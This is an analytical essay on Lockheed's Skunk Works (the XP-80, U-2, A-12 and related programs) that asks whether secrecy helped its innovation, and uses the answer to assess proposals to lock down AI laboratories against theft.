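# What the Skunk Works shows about secrecy and innovation

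## The Skunk Works and the argument about secrecy

The Skunk Works is the advanced development division of Lockheed Martin, the American aerospace and defense company. It designs and builds experimental and military aircraft, most of them under government secrecy. Its best-known products are the U-2 spy plane, the A-12 and SR-71 Blackbirds, and the F-117 stealth attack aircraft. Small teams produced all of these in secret, so the division has become a standard example for people who argue that tight security and invention can go together.

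The division dates its founding to June 1943. The US Army wanted a jet fighter to answer the new German jets, and Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's chief engineer, picked a team to build one. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* reports that work started on a handshake, that the formal contract didn't arrive until October 16, and that the team designed and built the prototype, the XP-80, in 143 days. Smithsonian magazine's *Secrets of the Skunk Works* puts the team at 23 engineers and the time at 215 days, which seems to run to the first flight. Lockheed had no spare floor space, so the team worked in a rented circus tent next to a foul-smelling factory. Johnson's people were told not to discuss the project outside the group and to be careful how they answered the telephone. The name came from Irv Culver, an engineer who began answering it with "Skonk Works", after a foul-smelling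 backwoods still in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*.

Lockheed later gave the division the official name Advanced Development Programs, according to Lockheed Martin's *Missions Impossible* (2016). It has stayed a small part of the company. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Skunk Works at 75* (2018) put it at about 4,000 workers and about 2% of Lockheed Martin's $51 billion business. Its main customers have been the Air Force, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA). The armed forces and the CIA supplied far more of the money than ARPA did, according to the Good Science Project, but DARPA was important to stealth. In March 1976 the Skunk Works gave DARPA a 250-page technical report on the design that evolved into the F-117. The government declassified the report in 2012 but still withholds some pages.

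Johnson's successor was Ben Rich, an engineer he had recruited in the 1950s. According to Lockheed Martin's *Ben Rich* (2020), Johnson told Rich in 1972 that he would retire in three years and would recommend him for the job. Rich got the job and backed the F-117's odd faceted shape, although Johnson disliked it. He retired in 1991 and later told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that there was still a lot he could not talk about.

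The Skunk Works keeps its aircraft secret mostly to delay countermeasures. Stephen Justice, a Skunk Works director, told Smithsonian magazine that an opponent can develop a defense against a new weapon with about a tenth of the time and resources that the weapon took. An aircraft keeps its advantage longer when the opponent doesn't know what it can do, or that it exists.

### Clearance, need-to-know and being "read in"

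Much of the argument about secrecy depends on the vocabulary of American security rules. The basic text, The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), sets three levels of classified information. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security.

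To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a *need-to-know*. A clearance means that an agency has found the person eligible for access. A need-to-know, under the order, means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires that specific information to do an authorized job. A general with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to see a Top Secret file that has nothing to do with his work.

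When the government considers the ordinary rules too loose for some classified information, it creates a *special access program*, which limits access more strictly than the information's classification level normally requires. Only a handful of senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary criteria for access will not protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small". Each program is a *compartment*, a part of the government's secrets that is controlled separately so that few people know them all.

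Suppose two engineers in the same building both hold Top Secret clearances. One designs the wing of a stealth aircraft. The other works on a missile in a different program and may not look at the wing drawings, because her job does not require them. If the aircraft program needs her help, under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), someone already inside the program requests access for her and writes a justification. An official must approve the request and she must sign a further agreement before she is briefed on what the program must protect and how. The manual calls this indoctrination; in everyday speech, she has been "read in". When she no longer needs access, security staff debrief her, but she must still keep silent about the program.

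The barriers between compartments are physical and administrative. When two programs share a secure facility and some staff know about only one of them, the Department of Defense requires a separate room or set of rooms. Before one program can transfer technology to another, the government managers of both must approve and record the transfer. A higher office must also approve it if the programs differ in category or classification level. These texts were written long after the U-2 was built, so they help define the terms but offer little evidence of daily practice in the 1950s.

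### Three practices that "secrecy" runs together

People use the one word for at least three different practices, and evidence about one of them may tell us nothing about the others.

*Secrecy toward outsiders* keeps a project's information from everyone not on its access list, while those on the list may talk freely with one another. Johnson imposed this kind of secrecy on the XP-80 team when he ordered that nobody discuss the aircraft outside the small organization.

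*Internal compartmentalization* keeps members of the same project or organization from seeing one another's work. In the example above, the wing designer, although read in, would not be able to see the engine data or the radar test results. An older Department of Defense regulation required officials to apply need-to-know inside special access programs as well as when deciding whom to admit to them.

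*Not publishing* keeps results out of journals and conferences and may involve no other precaution. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading AI laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. Yet, he wrote, thousands of people had access to the important secrets, the laboratories had almost no background checks or separation between teams, and staff talked at parties.

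A laboratory that stops publishing loses corrections from outside readers, but its staff can still read other researchers' papers and consult each other. Secrecy toward outsiders also cuts off informal conversation with colleagues elsewhere. Internal compartmentalization limits even what people working on the problem can tell each other.

Much of the research on innovation is about that last exchange. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) review the field in *Secret Innovation* and find broad agreement that openness helps. They define openness as an organization encouraging its employees to share ideas with colleagues. A project can meet this definition even if it is sealed off from the outside world.

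In practice, secrecy toward outsiders is harder to separate from secrecy within an organization. Joseph and Poznansky also argue that agencies need some internal secrecy to keep secrets from outsiders, because a foreign service may have an agent among the staff, and an employee may leak documents without understanding the harm that could result. Both risks grow with the number of people who know. A project that wants to keep secrets from outsiders without compartmentalizing internally therefore probably has to stay small or trust its people a great deal.

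### The claim and the reply

This section examines the claim that restricting information cripples research. The argument is that people cannot build on or correct results they have not seen, and that they waste effort on problems colleagues have already solved. The classification system itself reflects some of this thinking. The preamble to the White House order on classification ties the nation's progress to the free flow of information, and the order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Physicists have put the case more strongly. Edward Teller recalled that when colleagues urged Niels Bohr to keep fission results from the Nazis, Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

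Defenders of secrecy reply by citing the Skunk Works. Lockheed says the division builds breakthrough technology "in abject secrecy at a pace impossible to rival". This is self-praise, but outsiders admire the division too. Air & Space Forces Magazine names officials of the Obama and Trump administrations who wanted the government to copy it. They wanted its speed, though, and the head of the division said that high-technology companies recommend less bureaucracy and more contractor control when they advise Congress. One can therefore admire the Skunk Works without crediting its secrecy.

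Joseph and Poznansky ask whether secretive agencies innovate because of their secrecy or in spite of it, and they offer a mechanism for "because of". Their model has a researcher and a manager. A risky idea needs a pilot study before anyone can judge it, and whoever authorizes the pilot takes most of the blame if it wastes money or causes a scandal. In an open agency that person is the manager. If the idea is too doubtful to deploy untested, the manager approves a pilot only when

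λ(e₁ + θ − c_D) > k_D

Here λ is the chance, judged beforehand, that the results will be good enough to go ahead. The value the manager then expects from the innovation is e₁, and θ is the improvement the pilot brings. The manager's cost of deploying the product is c_D, and k_D is the cost of the pilot. In a secret agency the researcher can run the pilot unseen and carry the risk herself, which she will do when

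λ(e₁ + θ − x·c_R) > k_R

She now bears the costs k_R and c_R herself, and x, a fraction below one, is the share of the deployment cost that falls on someone who did not make the decision. Some ideas fail the first test but pass the second, and these are tried only where there is secrecy.

The paper illustrates this result with a success, the CORONA reconnaissance satellite, and a disgrace, the CIA's mind-control program MKULTRA. It shows that secrecy can help but doesn't estimate how often it does. In the model, secrecy helps by hiding research from a superior, and the model gives no reason to hide one engineer's work from another.

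### The proposals to lock down AI laboratories

The old argument about secrecy has come back because several writers want AI companies to adopt the kind of security used in weapons programs. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human intellectual work, within a few years, and he thought China would steal it unless the laboratories tightened their security.

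He wanted to protect a model's *weights*, the large file of numbers that makes up a finished AI model, and what he called algorithmic secrets, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A more neutral term for these is *algorithmic insights*. He thought protecting the insights was more urgent because laboratories were working out the key methods years before the final model would exist, and he thought they were worth as much as having ten times the computing power or more. His proposed measures include data centers with no outside connection, researchers working inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling intelligence secrets), extreme vetting, sign-off by several people before any code runs, and "rigid information siloing".

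The two assets need different protection. Weights are a file, which a company can guard closely while its researchers go on talking to each other. An insight can be passed on in conversation. Aschenbrenner compares it to the methods of quantitative trading firms, which an employee could give away in an hour. To protect insights, a laboratory has to restrict who hears what, so the objection that security slows research applies mainly to this half of his program.

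He replies that a laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to its competitors, but if all of them accept it the country gains, because a national lead built at 90% of the speed is better than no lead after a theft. He adds that tightening security gradually will hurt less than a last-minute government crackdown.

The first answer is weaker than it looks, because the 10% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the growth of a lead depends on the difference between two speeds. If a rival who steals nothing advances at half the American pace, a 10% slowdown in American research still lets the lead grow at four-fifths of its earlier rate. If the rival advances at 90% of the American pace, the same slowdown stops the lead from growing. Aschenbrenner believed that American laboratories would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, which would be closer to the first case.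 He does not try to find out how much security slows research, though his conclusion depends heavily on it.

Aschenbrenner's historical example doesn't settle the question either. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements on graphite. The Germans then had nothing to check their own mistaken measurement against, and by Aschenbrenner's account this sent their bomb project down the wrong path. The example supports not publishing, but it doesn't show what happens when colleagues aren't allowed to see one another's work.

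Later proposals share the premise. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories, and notes that a US government commission on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the kind of site such a project would need, where information is divided between working areas and few people have access to more than one. The US government has not adopted this approach so far. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for overseeing frontier AI developers and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

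### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who cite the Skunk Works against the critics of secrecy may be drawing the weak conclusion that secrecy does not always prevent innovation, or the strong one that it does little harm.

One case is enough to establish the weak conclusion that secrecy does not always cripple research, if the team invented something new and did so under real secrecy.

Successes alone cannot establish the strong conclusion. An aircraft that a secret team delivered on time might have been finished sooner, cost less or flown better if more people had seen the drawings. To judge the effect of secrecy, one has to compare similar work done with and without it, or at least count the secret projects that failed as well as those that succeeded. The public record is a poor basis for such a count. In 2018 a company spokeswoman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the known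 projects were only about 15% of the Skunk Works' current work.

The lock-down proposals depend on something close to the strong conclusion being true of internal compartmentalization in exploratory research, where nobody can specify the result in advance and often nobody can specify the question either. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a given laboratory need the key details of a given breakthrough. That may be right once the breakthrough exists, but before then somebody would have to decide who needs to know about it without knowing what it is.

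## How the Skunk Works organized its people and its secrets

Kelly Johnson wanted a shop like the Skunk Works before he had a secret project for it. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (Good Science Project, 2024) quotes his memoir, in which he recalls "pestering" Robert Gross, Lockheed's chairman, and Hall Hibbard, his own superior, for an experimental department. He wanted designers and shop workers to develop aircraft side by side, without purchasing or administrative departments slowing them down. The Army's order for a jet fighter gave him his chance. Lockheed was building about 28 aircraft a day for the war, and Gross had hardly any people, machines or floor space to spare. Gross also expected nothing to come of the jet, but he let Johnson go ahead, provided that Johnson found his own engineers, production staff and space.

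### The XP-80 and its calendar

Along with the 23 engineers, Johnson borrowed about 30 mechanics from the main plant, according to *Skunk Works*, Ben Rich's 1994 memoir with Leo Janos. (The Good Science Project counts 22 engineers plus Johnson.) He bought out a small machine shop for its tools and gave the team its own purchasing department. Only two officers had permission to look inside the tent. Nine days after the project began, a colonel and a major came to inspect a full-size mock-up. Johnson remembered only six military people being involved.

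The figure of 143 days counts to the aircraft's delivery, and the figure of 215 days counts to its first flight. Johnson had promised to build a jet within 180 days and asked when the time would start. On June 8, 1943, General Frank Carroll, the commander of Wright Field, answered that a letter of intent would be ready by 1:30 that afternoon, that a plane left for Burbank at two, and that the time would start then. The team delivered the aircraft on day 143, in the last days of October. It first flew on January 8, 1944, 214 days after June 8, or day 215 if June 8 counts as the first day.

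Johnson was 37 days early because he had promised to build the aircraft, but he would have been about five weeks late if he had promised to fly it. The result also depends on the start date. Counted from the formal contract of October 16, the work would have taken less than two weeks.

### Fourteen rules, one of them about security

Johnson eventually summarized his methods in fourteen rules, which Lockheed Martin publishes. Most of them cover who makes decisions, how many people take part and how much paperwork they produce.

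Several rules give the contractor authority that a military customer would normally keep. Under rule 1, the manager has practically complete control of the program and reports to a division president or higher. An engineer with a problem could therefore get a yes or no from Johnson on the spot. Rule 7 makes the contractor responsible for getting good bids from suppliers, and Johnson thought commercial bidding often worked better than the military kind. Rule 8 leaves more of the basic inspection to the suppliers, so that nobody repeats it. Rule 9 lets the contractor flight-test its own aircraft, at least in the early stages, because Johnson believed that a company that doesn't test its designs soon loses the ability to make new ones.

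Rule 3 limits the number of people with any connection to the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10% and 25% of the staff on what Johnson called normal systems. Rule 14 supports this limit by requiring ways to reward good work with pay that does not depend on how many people someone supervises. Otherwise, the surest way for a manager to earn more is to hire more staff. Under Rule 2, the customer and the contractor should each have a small but strong project office. Because Wright Field had such an office, Johnson could telephone his counterpart there and get a decision the same morning.

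Three more rules deal with records. Drawings must be simple and easy to change (rule 4). The team must write few reports but record important work thoroughly (rule 5). A monthly cost review must cover the money already spent and committed, as well as the projected cost to the end of the program (rule 6). Johnson wanted to know early if the money was going to run out.

The customer has duties too. Under Rule 10, both sides must agree on the specification well before they sign a contract. Johnson recommended that the specification list the important military requirements that the aircraft would knowingly not meet, with the reasons. Rule 11 requires the customer to provide money on time, so that the contractor doesn't have to keep borrowing. Rule 12 requires trust and daily contact between the two sides, which reduce misunderstandings and correspondence.

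Rule 13 is the only one of the fourteen that mentions security. It requires strict control of outsiders' access to the project and its people. None of the rules restricts what members of the project may tell one another.

Rule 3 does help security, because a smaller staff means fewer people who could leak. But Johnson said he liked small groups because they worked quickly and he could keep close control over them. When Rich arrived in December 1954, Johnson's assistant gave him an earlier version of the rules, a list of ten. The five that Rich quotes are all about finishing a good aircraft on time rather than security, and one of them accepts extra weight if using a part from stock will avoid a delay.

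### Who knew about the U-2

President Eisenhower approved the U-2 in November 1954. The fullest account of how it stayed secret is a history by CIA historians Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach (CIA, 1992), which was itself secret. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, the CIA released a heavily redacted version of the U-2 part in 1998 and a fuller text later, in response to a 2005 request.

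At first very few people knew about the project. CIA director Allen Dulles picked Richard Bissell to run it, told him it was too secret to explain, and handed him a packet of documents. At Lockheed, Johnson had clearance to tell only Gross and Hibbard, according to Core Memory's *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things*. Within a week he had pulled his first engineers off other Lockheed projects, and he could not tell their supervisors why.

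Bissell kept his own staff apart from the rest of the CIA. The project had its own people for contracts, finance, supplies, communications and security, so it rarely needed help from other parts of the agency. Its April 1955 plan put 25 people at headquarters, 18 from the CIA and 7 from the Air Force, according to a less redacted copy of the CIA history.

Rich's first day shows how Johnson brought people into secret work. Johnson had asked the main plant to lend him someone who understood heat, without saying why. When Rich arrived, Johnson had him sign a secrecy form, warned him that he could face twenty years in prison, and said he would tell him only what his job required.

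Johnson then told Rich that the aircraft would fly at least 15,000 feet above any Soviet fighter or missile and photograph the Soviet Union from end to end. He named the people designing the cameras and lenses and said how long the rolls of film would be. Rich was there to work on air intakes, cabin heating, hydraulics and fuel control, and didn't need to know about the film for any of that.

Johnson withheld the customer's identity from Rich under need-to-know. Rich assumed the customer was the Air Force until Ed Baldwin, the structural designer, told him over lunch that the CIA was running everything. Baldwin also passed on rumors about who would fly the aircraft and where the pilots would train.

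### How freely people talked inside

People at the Skunk Works sat so close together that it was hard to keep secrets from the person at the next desk. Rich remembered desks that touched, blacked-out windows sealed for security, and no secretaries or janitors because the work was too secret. The CIA historians describe engineers working no more than 50 feet from the assembly line. When the mechanics had trouble building a part, the engineers gathered them around the drafting tables and usually fixed the design within hours. They penciled changes on the drawings instead of writing memos.

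This evidence is less independent than it seems, because the historians based the passage on an interview with Rich. His memoir, written forty years after the events, isn't reliable in every detail. In it, Johnson's assistant whispers the name "U-2" in December 1954, but the Air Force did not choose that name until the following July. Rich works in an office with six other engineers in one chapter and in a room with thirty-five people in the next. Still, the main point does not depend on Rich alone, since Johnson's memoir describes the same arrangement of designers and shop workers and says he had wanted it from the start.

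Rich kept designers and shop workers in close contact when he ran the division. On the stealth prototype of the 1970s, designers spent at least a third of the day on the shop floor, and two or three shop workers were usually upstairs in the design room. The engineer responsible for weight talked to the one responsible for structure, who talked to the designer, who talked to the flight tester. Rich says they all sat two feet apart.

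Rich and Janos, however, write that the Skunk Works ran on "a tight-lipped need-to-know basis". Johnson wrote in 1981 that very few people ever knew all aspects of the Blackbird program because of tight security. In the same article, reprinted in the CIA's *About an Airplane*, he mentions thousands of people and more than 300 subcontractors and partners.

The designers could talk freely even if few people knew the whole program, because the design group was a small part of it. Rich put the Blackbird design group at 75 people. An engineer in Burbank could ask his neighbor what a part was for, while a machinist at a subcontractor might never learn. Johnson knew enough about the whole program to settle a question between two people who each knew only some of it, which may be one reason the restrictions on everyone else did less harm.

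The U-2 program's strictest internal compartmentalization covered its photographs. The CIA, which owned the aircraft, created a new system of compartments for them, and the restrictions often limited what even its own cleared analysts could do with the pictures.

In its engineering work, the Skunk Works maintained strong secrecy toward outsiders but compartmentalized information only patchily inside. This makes it a poor precedent for anyone who wants to stop researchers on the same problem from seeing one another's work.

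### What suppliers learned

Every aircraft company buys some parts from other firms, so Johnson and the CIA had to decide how much to tell their suppliers. That depended largely on the *interface*, the agreed points where two parts of a design meet. An interface let a supplier build one part without knowing what was inside the other.

The altimeters had a simple interface, but ordering them still revealed information about the project. Johnson asked for instruments calibrated to 80,000 feet from a company whose altimeters stopped at 45,000, which surprised the people there. CIA security staff quickly briefed several company officials and invented a cover story about experimental rocket planes.

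It was harder to keep details of the aircraft from the engine's builders. Pratt & Whitney was modifying an existing jet engine to run higher than any had before, so its engineers had to know how high the aircraft would fly. A separate contract might have exposed the project, so the Air Force concealed the purchase by diverting engines from those the company was already building for bombers, tankers and fighters.

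The U-2 needed a special fuel because ordinary fuel would have boiled away at its altitude. Getting it required the help of an insider, James Doolittle, a retired general and Shell vice president who had long been involved in aerial reconnaissance. He arranged for Shell to develop a special kerosene. Shell needed some of the same petroleum byproducts for its Flit bug spray, and making several hundred thousand gallons of the fuel caused a nationwide shortage of Flit.

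The CIA deliberately used almost no security for the U-2's camera lenses. James Baker of Harvard was designing them while also working on classified lenses for the Air Force and unclassified ones for the Smithsonian Institution. Herbert Miller of the CIA told him to work on the U-2 lenses in the open and not try to classify the documents, because Miller thought special precautions would draw attention and slow the work. The agency's historians call this "hiding in the open" and judge it very successful.

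Baker still had to know about the aircraft, because his lens needed to fit inside it. In January 1955 he flew to California to ask Johnson for another six inches of space. Johnson replied that he would sell his grandmother for six more inches, and Baker went home to design something smaller.

Engineers from different companies worked together even more closely on the Blackbird. William Brown of Pratt & Whitney credited part of its success to trust, direct exchange between engineers, and the freedom to change the engine or the aircraft with little contractual paperwork. He thought open cooperation with Lockheed had produced better results than dealing at arm's length. Johnson recounts in the same CIA collection that Lockheed also wrote up its research on titanium and gave the reports to the suppliers who machined more than half of its parts. The suppliers would have struggled to make good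 parts without that research.

### Cover names and hidden payments

The U-2's contracts had to conceal who was buying the aircraft. On December 22, 1954, the CIA signed a preliminary letter contract with Lockheed under the codename OARFISH. The agency called the project AQUATONE, and the Air Force called it OILSTONE. The first money came from a reserve that the CIA director could spend on covert activities with the approval of the president and the budget director.

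Work had begun without a formal contract, and Lockheed soon needed cash. On February 21, 1955, Bissell wrote a check and mailed it to Johnson's home. Rich remembered more than one check, totaling more than a million dollars, and said Johnson banked the money through an invented company called C & J Engineering, after his initials. The drawings carried that name instead of Lockheed's.

Suppliers sent parts for the imaginary company, C & J Engineering, to a mail drop in Sunland, a remote part of the San Fernando Valley. As the boxes piled up, the cover began to attract attention. The local postmaster couldn't find the company in the telephone book, so he sent an inspector to follow the unmarked van that collected the parts. Security men caught the inspector outside the Burbank plant and made him sign secrecy forms.

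The project disguised its people and gave the aircraft a misleading name. Engineers traveled under aliases. The CIA's pilots were officially Lockheed employees taking part in a study of weather and high-altitude performance. Two Air Force officers searched the list of official aircraft types for one that would hide the plane's reconnaissance role and chose "utility", the U in U-2.

### Secrecy as a shield from bureaucracy

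The best argument that secrecy helped the Skunk Works is that an official who doesn't know about a project can't visit it, demand a review or ask for changes. Documents on the U-2 offer some support for this.

James Killian, a science adviser who was at the meeting, recalled that Eisenhower wanted the project handled unconventionally, to keep it out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries between the services. Security rules gave officials a legal way to avoid some of that bureaucracy. The CIA's *CONTRACT NO. SC-58 LOCKHEED AIRCRAFT CORPORATION BURBANK CALIFORNIA PROJECT (SANITIZED) (AQUATONE)* (1957) justified negotiating a contract for U-2 technicians without formal advertising on the grounds that an open competition would have disclosed what equipment they serviced.

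The arrangement also protected the specification from added requirements. In October 1954 the Air Force's development command at Wright Field had argued against Johnson's design and in favor of a rival from Bell. The Bell aircraft had two engines, wheels, and an armored and pressurized cockpit, so the whole Air Force could use it for different kinds of missions. These features were reasonable, but they added weight, and Johnson needed a light aircraft to get above Soviet defenses. Once the CIA was the customer, those officers had little chance to press for them. The CIA proposed to give Lockheed performance requirements instead of the stricter technical specifications the Air Force would normally have imposed, and Johnson agreed that this would save a lot of money.

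Johnson also used secrecy to gain control within his own company. In November 1954 Lockheed was busy with other work, and senior management sent him to Washington with instructions not to commit to anything. An Air Force official told him that he was essentially being drafted. The CIA historians think he was already willing and used the remark to win over his superiors. He also told Gross and Hibbard that secrecy required him to run everything from design to manufacture in the Skunk Works, and they agreed. Core Memory describes their agreement as perhaps the biggest moment in the division's history, because it gave him control of full production as well as prototypes.

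Rich wrote that working in isolation under tight security also gave the staff an unusual camaraderie. That's plausible, though long hours and a famous boss probably contributed.

### The rival explanation

Johnson gave most of the credit to things other than secrecy. In his memoir's advice on running a Skunk Works, he stresses one manager with real authority, a small staff of capable people, little paperwork, and customers who can decide quickly. The Good Science Project reduces his advice to three similar principles, none of which is secrecy. Rob Weiss, a later head of the division, also didn't mention secrecy when he gave a similar summary in Air Force Magazine's *The Skunk Works Secret Formula*. He wanted a small, talented team, trust between company and government, and a few firm requirements set early.

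Their opinion isn't proof, since both men had reason to credit management rather than circumstance. It would help to find projects that had one ingredient but not the other.

The JetStar was a small business jet, so it didn't need the secrecy of a spy plane, but the Skunk Works built it in its usual way. Rich recalled that 55 engineers took eight months and that six visitors came to inspect the mock-up. When the division later modified the aircraft for the Navy, 300 people came to the equivalent meeting. That job was somewhat more complicated and took 27 months.

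Frank Heart, who led the ARPANET project at the research firm BBN, also believed in having a few very good people who all knew about the whole project. BBN built key equipment for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The ARPANET was not secret, though, and Heart's team was roughly a tenth the size of a Skunk Works project team.

By contrast, Sea Shadow, a top-secret prototype of a stealth ship, combined secrecy with a large bureaucracy. Lockheed politics obliged Rich to hand the contract to the company's Ocean Division. He sent a team of six from the Skunk Works to lead the program, but the division put 85 administrators on it and the Navy added 50 overseers. One officer demanded to know where the paint locker was, because every naval ship had one. Secrecy kept out the public but not the people with clearance who wanted a say in the program.

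These comparisons favor the rival explanation, although they are few and most come from Rich, who disliked working for the Navy. They suggest that secrecy helps only if the customer keeps the list of cleared people short. A willing customer can also limit the number of reviewers on an open project, but a security rule may be easier to enforce than a request to be left alone.

"What the Skunk Works does is secret. How it does it is not," Johnson wrote, but he complained that "very seldom has the formula been followed." He thought most companies wanted the results but would not give one person that much authority.

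When another part of Lockheed was developing the Cheyenne helicopter for the Army, Johnson trained the program's leader and six supervisors at the Skunk Works for half a year. Within six months, the program had a purchasing department larger than his whole engineering department, which was working on seven projects. By the time the Army canceled the contract, it had 145 of its people on the program. Johnson said the CIA and the Air Force together had never had more than six representatives at the Skunk Works for the U-2 and SR-71.

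Secrecy may have made the method harder to copy. In the early 1970s Northrop, a rival aircraft company, tried to hire Rich to run its own Skunk Works. Johnson told him it would never work, because most managements don't trust an independent operation that security rules prevent them from watching. He predicted a dozen managers would supervise Rich's every move. Rich stayed at Lockheed, where Gross had trusted Johnson with that kind of independence since 1943.

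## What the U-2, Blackbird and F-117 programs delivered

Lockheed delivered the U-2 on time and for less than the agreed price. A few years later, the same workshop built the A-12 under the same manager and for the same customer, but it flew almost a year late and cost more than twice the original estimate. The A-12 was much harder to build. Both projects were secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference.

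| Aircraft | Go-ahead | First flight | Ready for use | Number | Price on the CIA's contract | Main technical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | November 1954 | August 1955 | June 1956 | 20 in the first order | $22.5 million agreed, $19.0 million final | Staying above 70,000 feet with enough fuel to cross a continent |
| A-12 | January 1960 | April 1962 | November 1965 | At least 13 | $96.6 million quoted, more than double in the end | Surviving the heat of long flights at three times the speed of sound |
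| SR-71 | December 1962 | December 1964 | 1966 | 31 ordered | None (Air Force purchase) | Fitting a second crew member and more sensors into the A-12 design |
| F-117 | November 1978 | June 1981 | October 1983 | 59 for service | None (Air Force purchase) | Flying a shape chosen for radar instead of aerodynamics |

### The U-2: a glider with a jet engine

The most important requirement for the U-2's designers was altitude. In 1954 Allen Donovan of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, who sat on an Air Force advisory panel, argued that a spy plane would be safe from Soviet fighters only if it stayed above 70,000 feet for its whole mission. The air there is so thin that a jet engine produces about 6% of its sea-level thrust. Donovan concluded that the aircraft needed a single engine, the long, narrow wings of a sailplane, and a structure too light for combat (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992, *The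 Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*). A second engine would add weight without making the plane safer, because if either engine failed, the pilot would have to fly home at about 34,000 feet, where Soviet fighters would be sure to shoot him down.

Kelly Johnson's design met all of these conditions, and the Air Force had already rejected it. He saved weight by giving up strength. The structure could take only 2.5 times the force of gravity, the limit for a transport aircraft. Three bolts held the tail on. The wings bolted to the sides of the body instead of sharing a beam that ran through it, which left room for a camera behind the pilot. The main landing gear weighed 208 pounds, and just after takeoff the pilot dropped the wheels that held up the wingtips. All this made the U-2 fragile and hard to fly, and it had three fatal crashes in 1956.

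The U-2 program kept to its schedule. In November 1954, a scientific panel under Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, gave the CIA a plan to build and deploy the aircraft within 20 months. Johnson promised a first test flight by August 2, 1955, and the U-2 flew in the first days of that month. It first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, 20 months after the plan.

The U-2 also came in under budget. The CIA's *Developing the U-2*, a less censored copy of the U-2 chapter, describes the negotiation. Lockheed asked for $26 million for 20 aircraft, a two-seat trainer and spare parts, with the Air Force supplying the engines. The CIA's lawyer replied that he had only $22.5 million. They agreed on that as a fixed price, with a review three-quarters of the way through in case costs ran over. The review proved unnecessary. The final bill for the 20 aircraft was $18,977,597, about $3.5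 million below the agreed price, and included a profit of $1,952,055.

That figure leaves out the engines and the cameras. Land's panel had expected the entire effort to cost $22 million, but Eisenhower authorized $35 million within weeks.

Lockheed also had a head start on the U-2 because it could reuse tools from its F-104 fighter. According to the CIA, only the wings and tail were unique to the U-2, and Lockheed made the rest with those tools. The historian Chris Pocock doubts this. In comments published alongside the declassified history in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013), he points out that a change of engine forced Lockheed to reshape the rear of the body. Even so, reusing tools was a large part of why the aircraft was cheap.

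The most original work went into the U-2's cameras, which Lockheed didn't make. The standard aerial cameras of the early 1950s could pick out objects 20 to 25 feet across from 33,000 feet. The CIA wanted to see things smaller than 10 feet from about twice that altitude, so it needed a camera almost four times as good. James Baker, the Harvard lens designer, first improved the lenses on an existing Air Force camera so that the U-2 would have a camera to carry. He then designed new lenses that could separate 60 lines per millimeter, and later a camera that could separate 100 and photograph from horizon to horizon through a single lens.

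Baker tested his designs on a computer at Boston University before he made any glass. His program traced the path of light through a proposed lens. For the lens of a camera with a 15-foot focal length, the program took 16 days to do calculations that would once have taken years. Engineers shelved that camera because the aircraft's vibration affected it so badly in a test flight in January 1957.

Land's panel had given the U-2 a good chance of avoiding detection, but Soviet radar followed its first flights accurately. Officials expected it to be useful over the Soviet Union for no more than two years, yet it lasted almost four, until a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's plane on May 1, 1960.

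### The A-12: heat, titanium and a late engine

The CIA began looking for a successor to the U-2 as soon as the plane entered service. In 1957 Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project, commissioned a study of how an aircraft's chance of being shot down depended on its speed, height and *radar cross-section*, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. McIninch reports in *The Oxcart Story* that the study found supersonic speed greatly reduced the chance of detection.

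Franklin Rodgers, a radar researcher working for the CIA, thought that an aircraft flying very high at two or three times the normal speed might go unnoticed on radar. Radar operators in the 1950s tracked aircraft by watching spots of light that faded from a screen, and such an aircraft would leave a spot so small and brief that an operator might not see it. Rodgers estimated that this would work near 90,000 feet with a radar cross-section below 10 square meters, preferably close to 5.

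Lockheed competed for the work with Convair, which built the B-58 bomber. Convair's design reflected less radar, but Lockheed's was expected to have slightly better range and altitude. Lockheed's would also cost less, at $96.6 million for 12 aircraft without engines, against Convair's $121.6 million. In August 1959 a panel from the Defense Department, the Air Force and the CIA chose Lockheed but insisted that Johnson first prove he could reduce the radar reflection.

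Lockheed put a full-size model on a pylon in Nevada and aimed radar at it. Rodgers and the physicist Edward Purcell theorized that a continuously curving surface would return fewer strong echoes, so Johnson added thin curved extensions along the sides of the body. His team also made the tail fins of laminated plastic, which, according to McIninch, nobody had used before for an important part of an aircraft's structure. The tests and adjustments took 18 months.

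These changes lowered the aircraft's maximum altitude, and Bissell was upset to learn that it would fall short of what he had promised Eisenhower. Johnson offered to remove 1,000 pounds of weight and add 2,000 pounds of fuel, then wrote in his log, "We have no performance margins left." He thought the project would be 12 times as hard as anything the Skunk Works had done.

Most of the difficulty came from heat. The A-12 was to fly at 3.2 times the speed of sound, and the air would heat its skin to more than 550°F, and parts of it to almost 900°F. Aluminum couldn't withstand those temperatures and steel was too heavy, so Johnson chose a titanium alloy, which is as strong as stainless steel at slightly more than half the weight.

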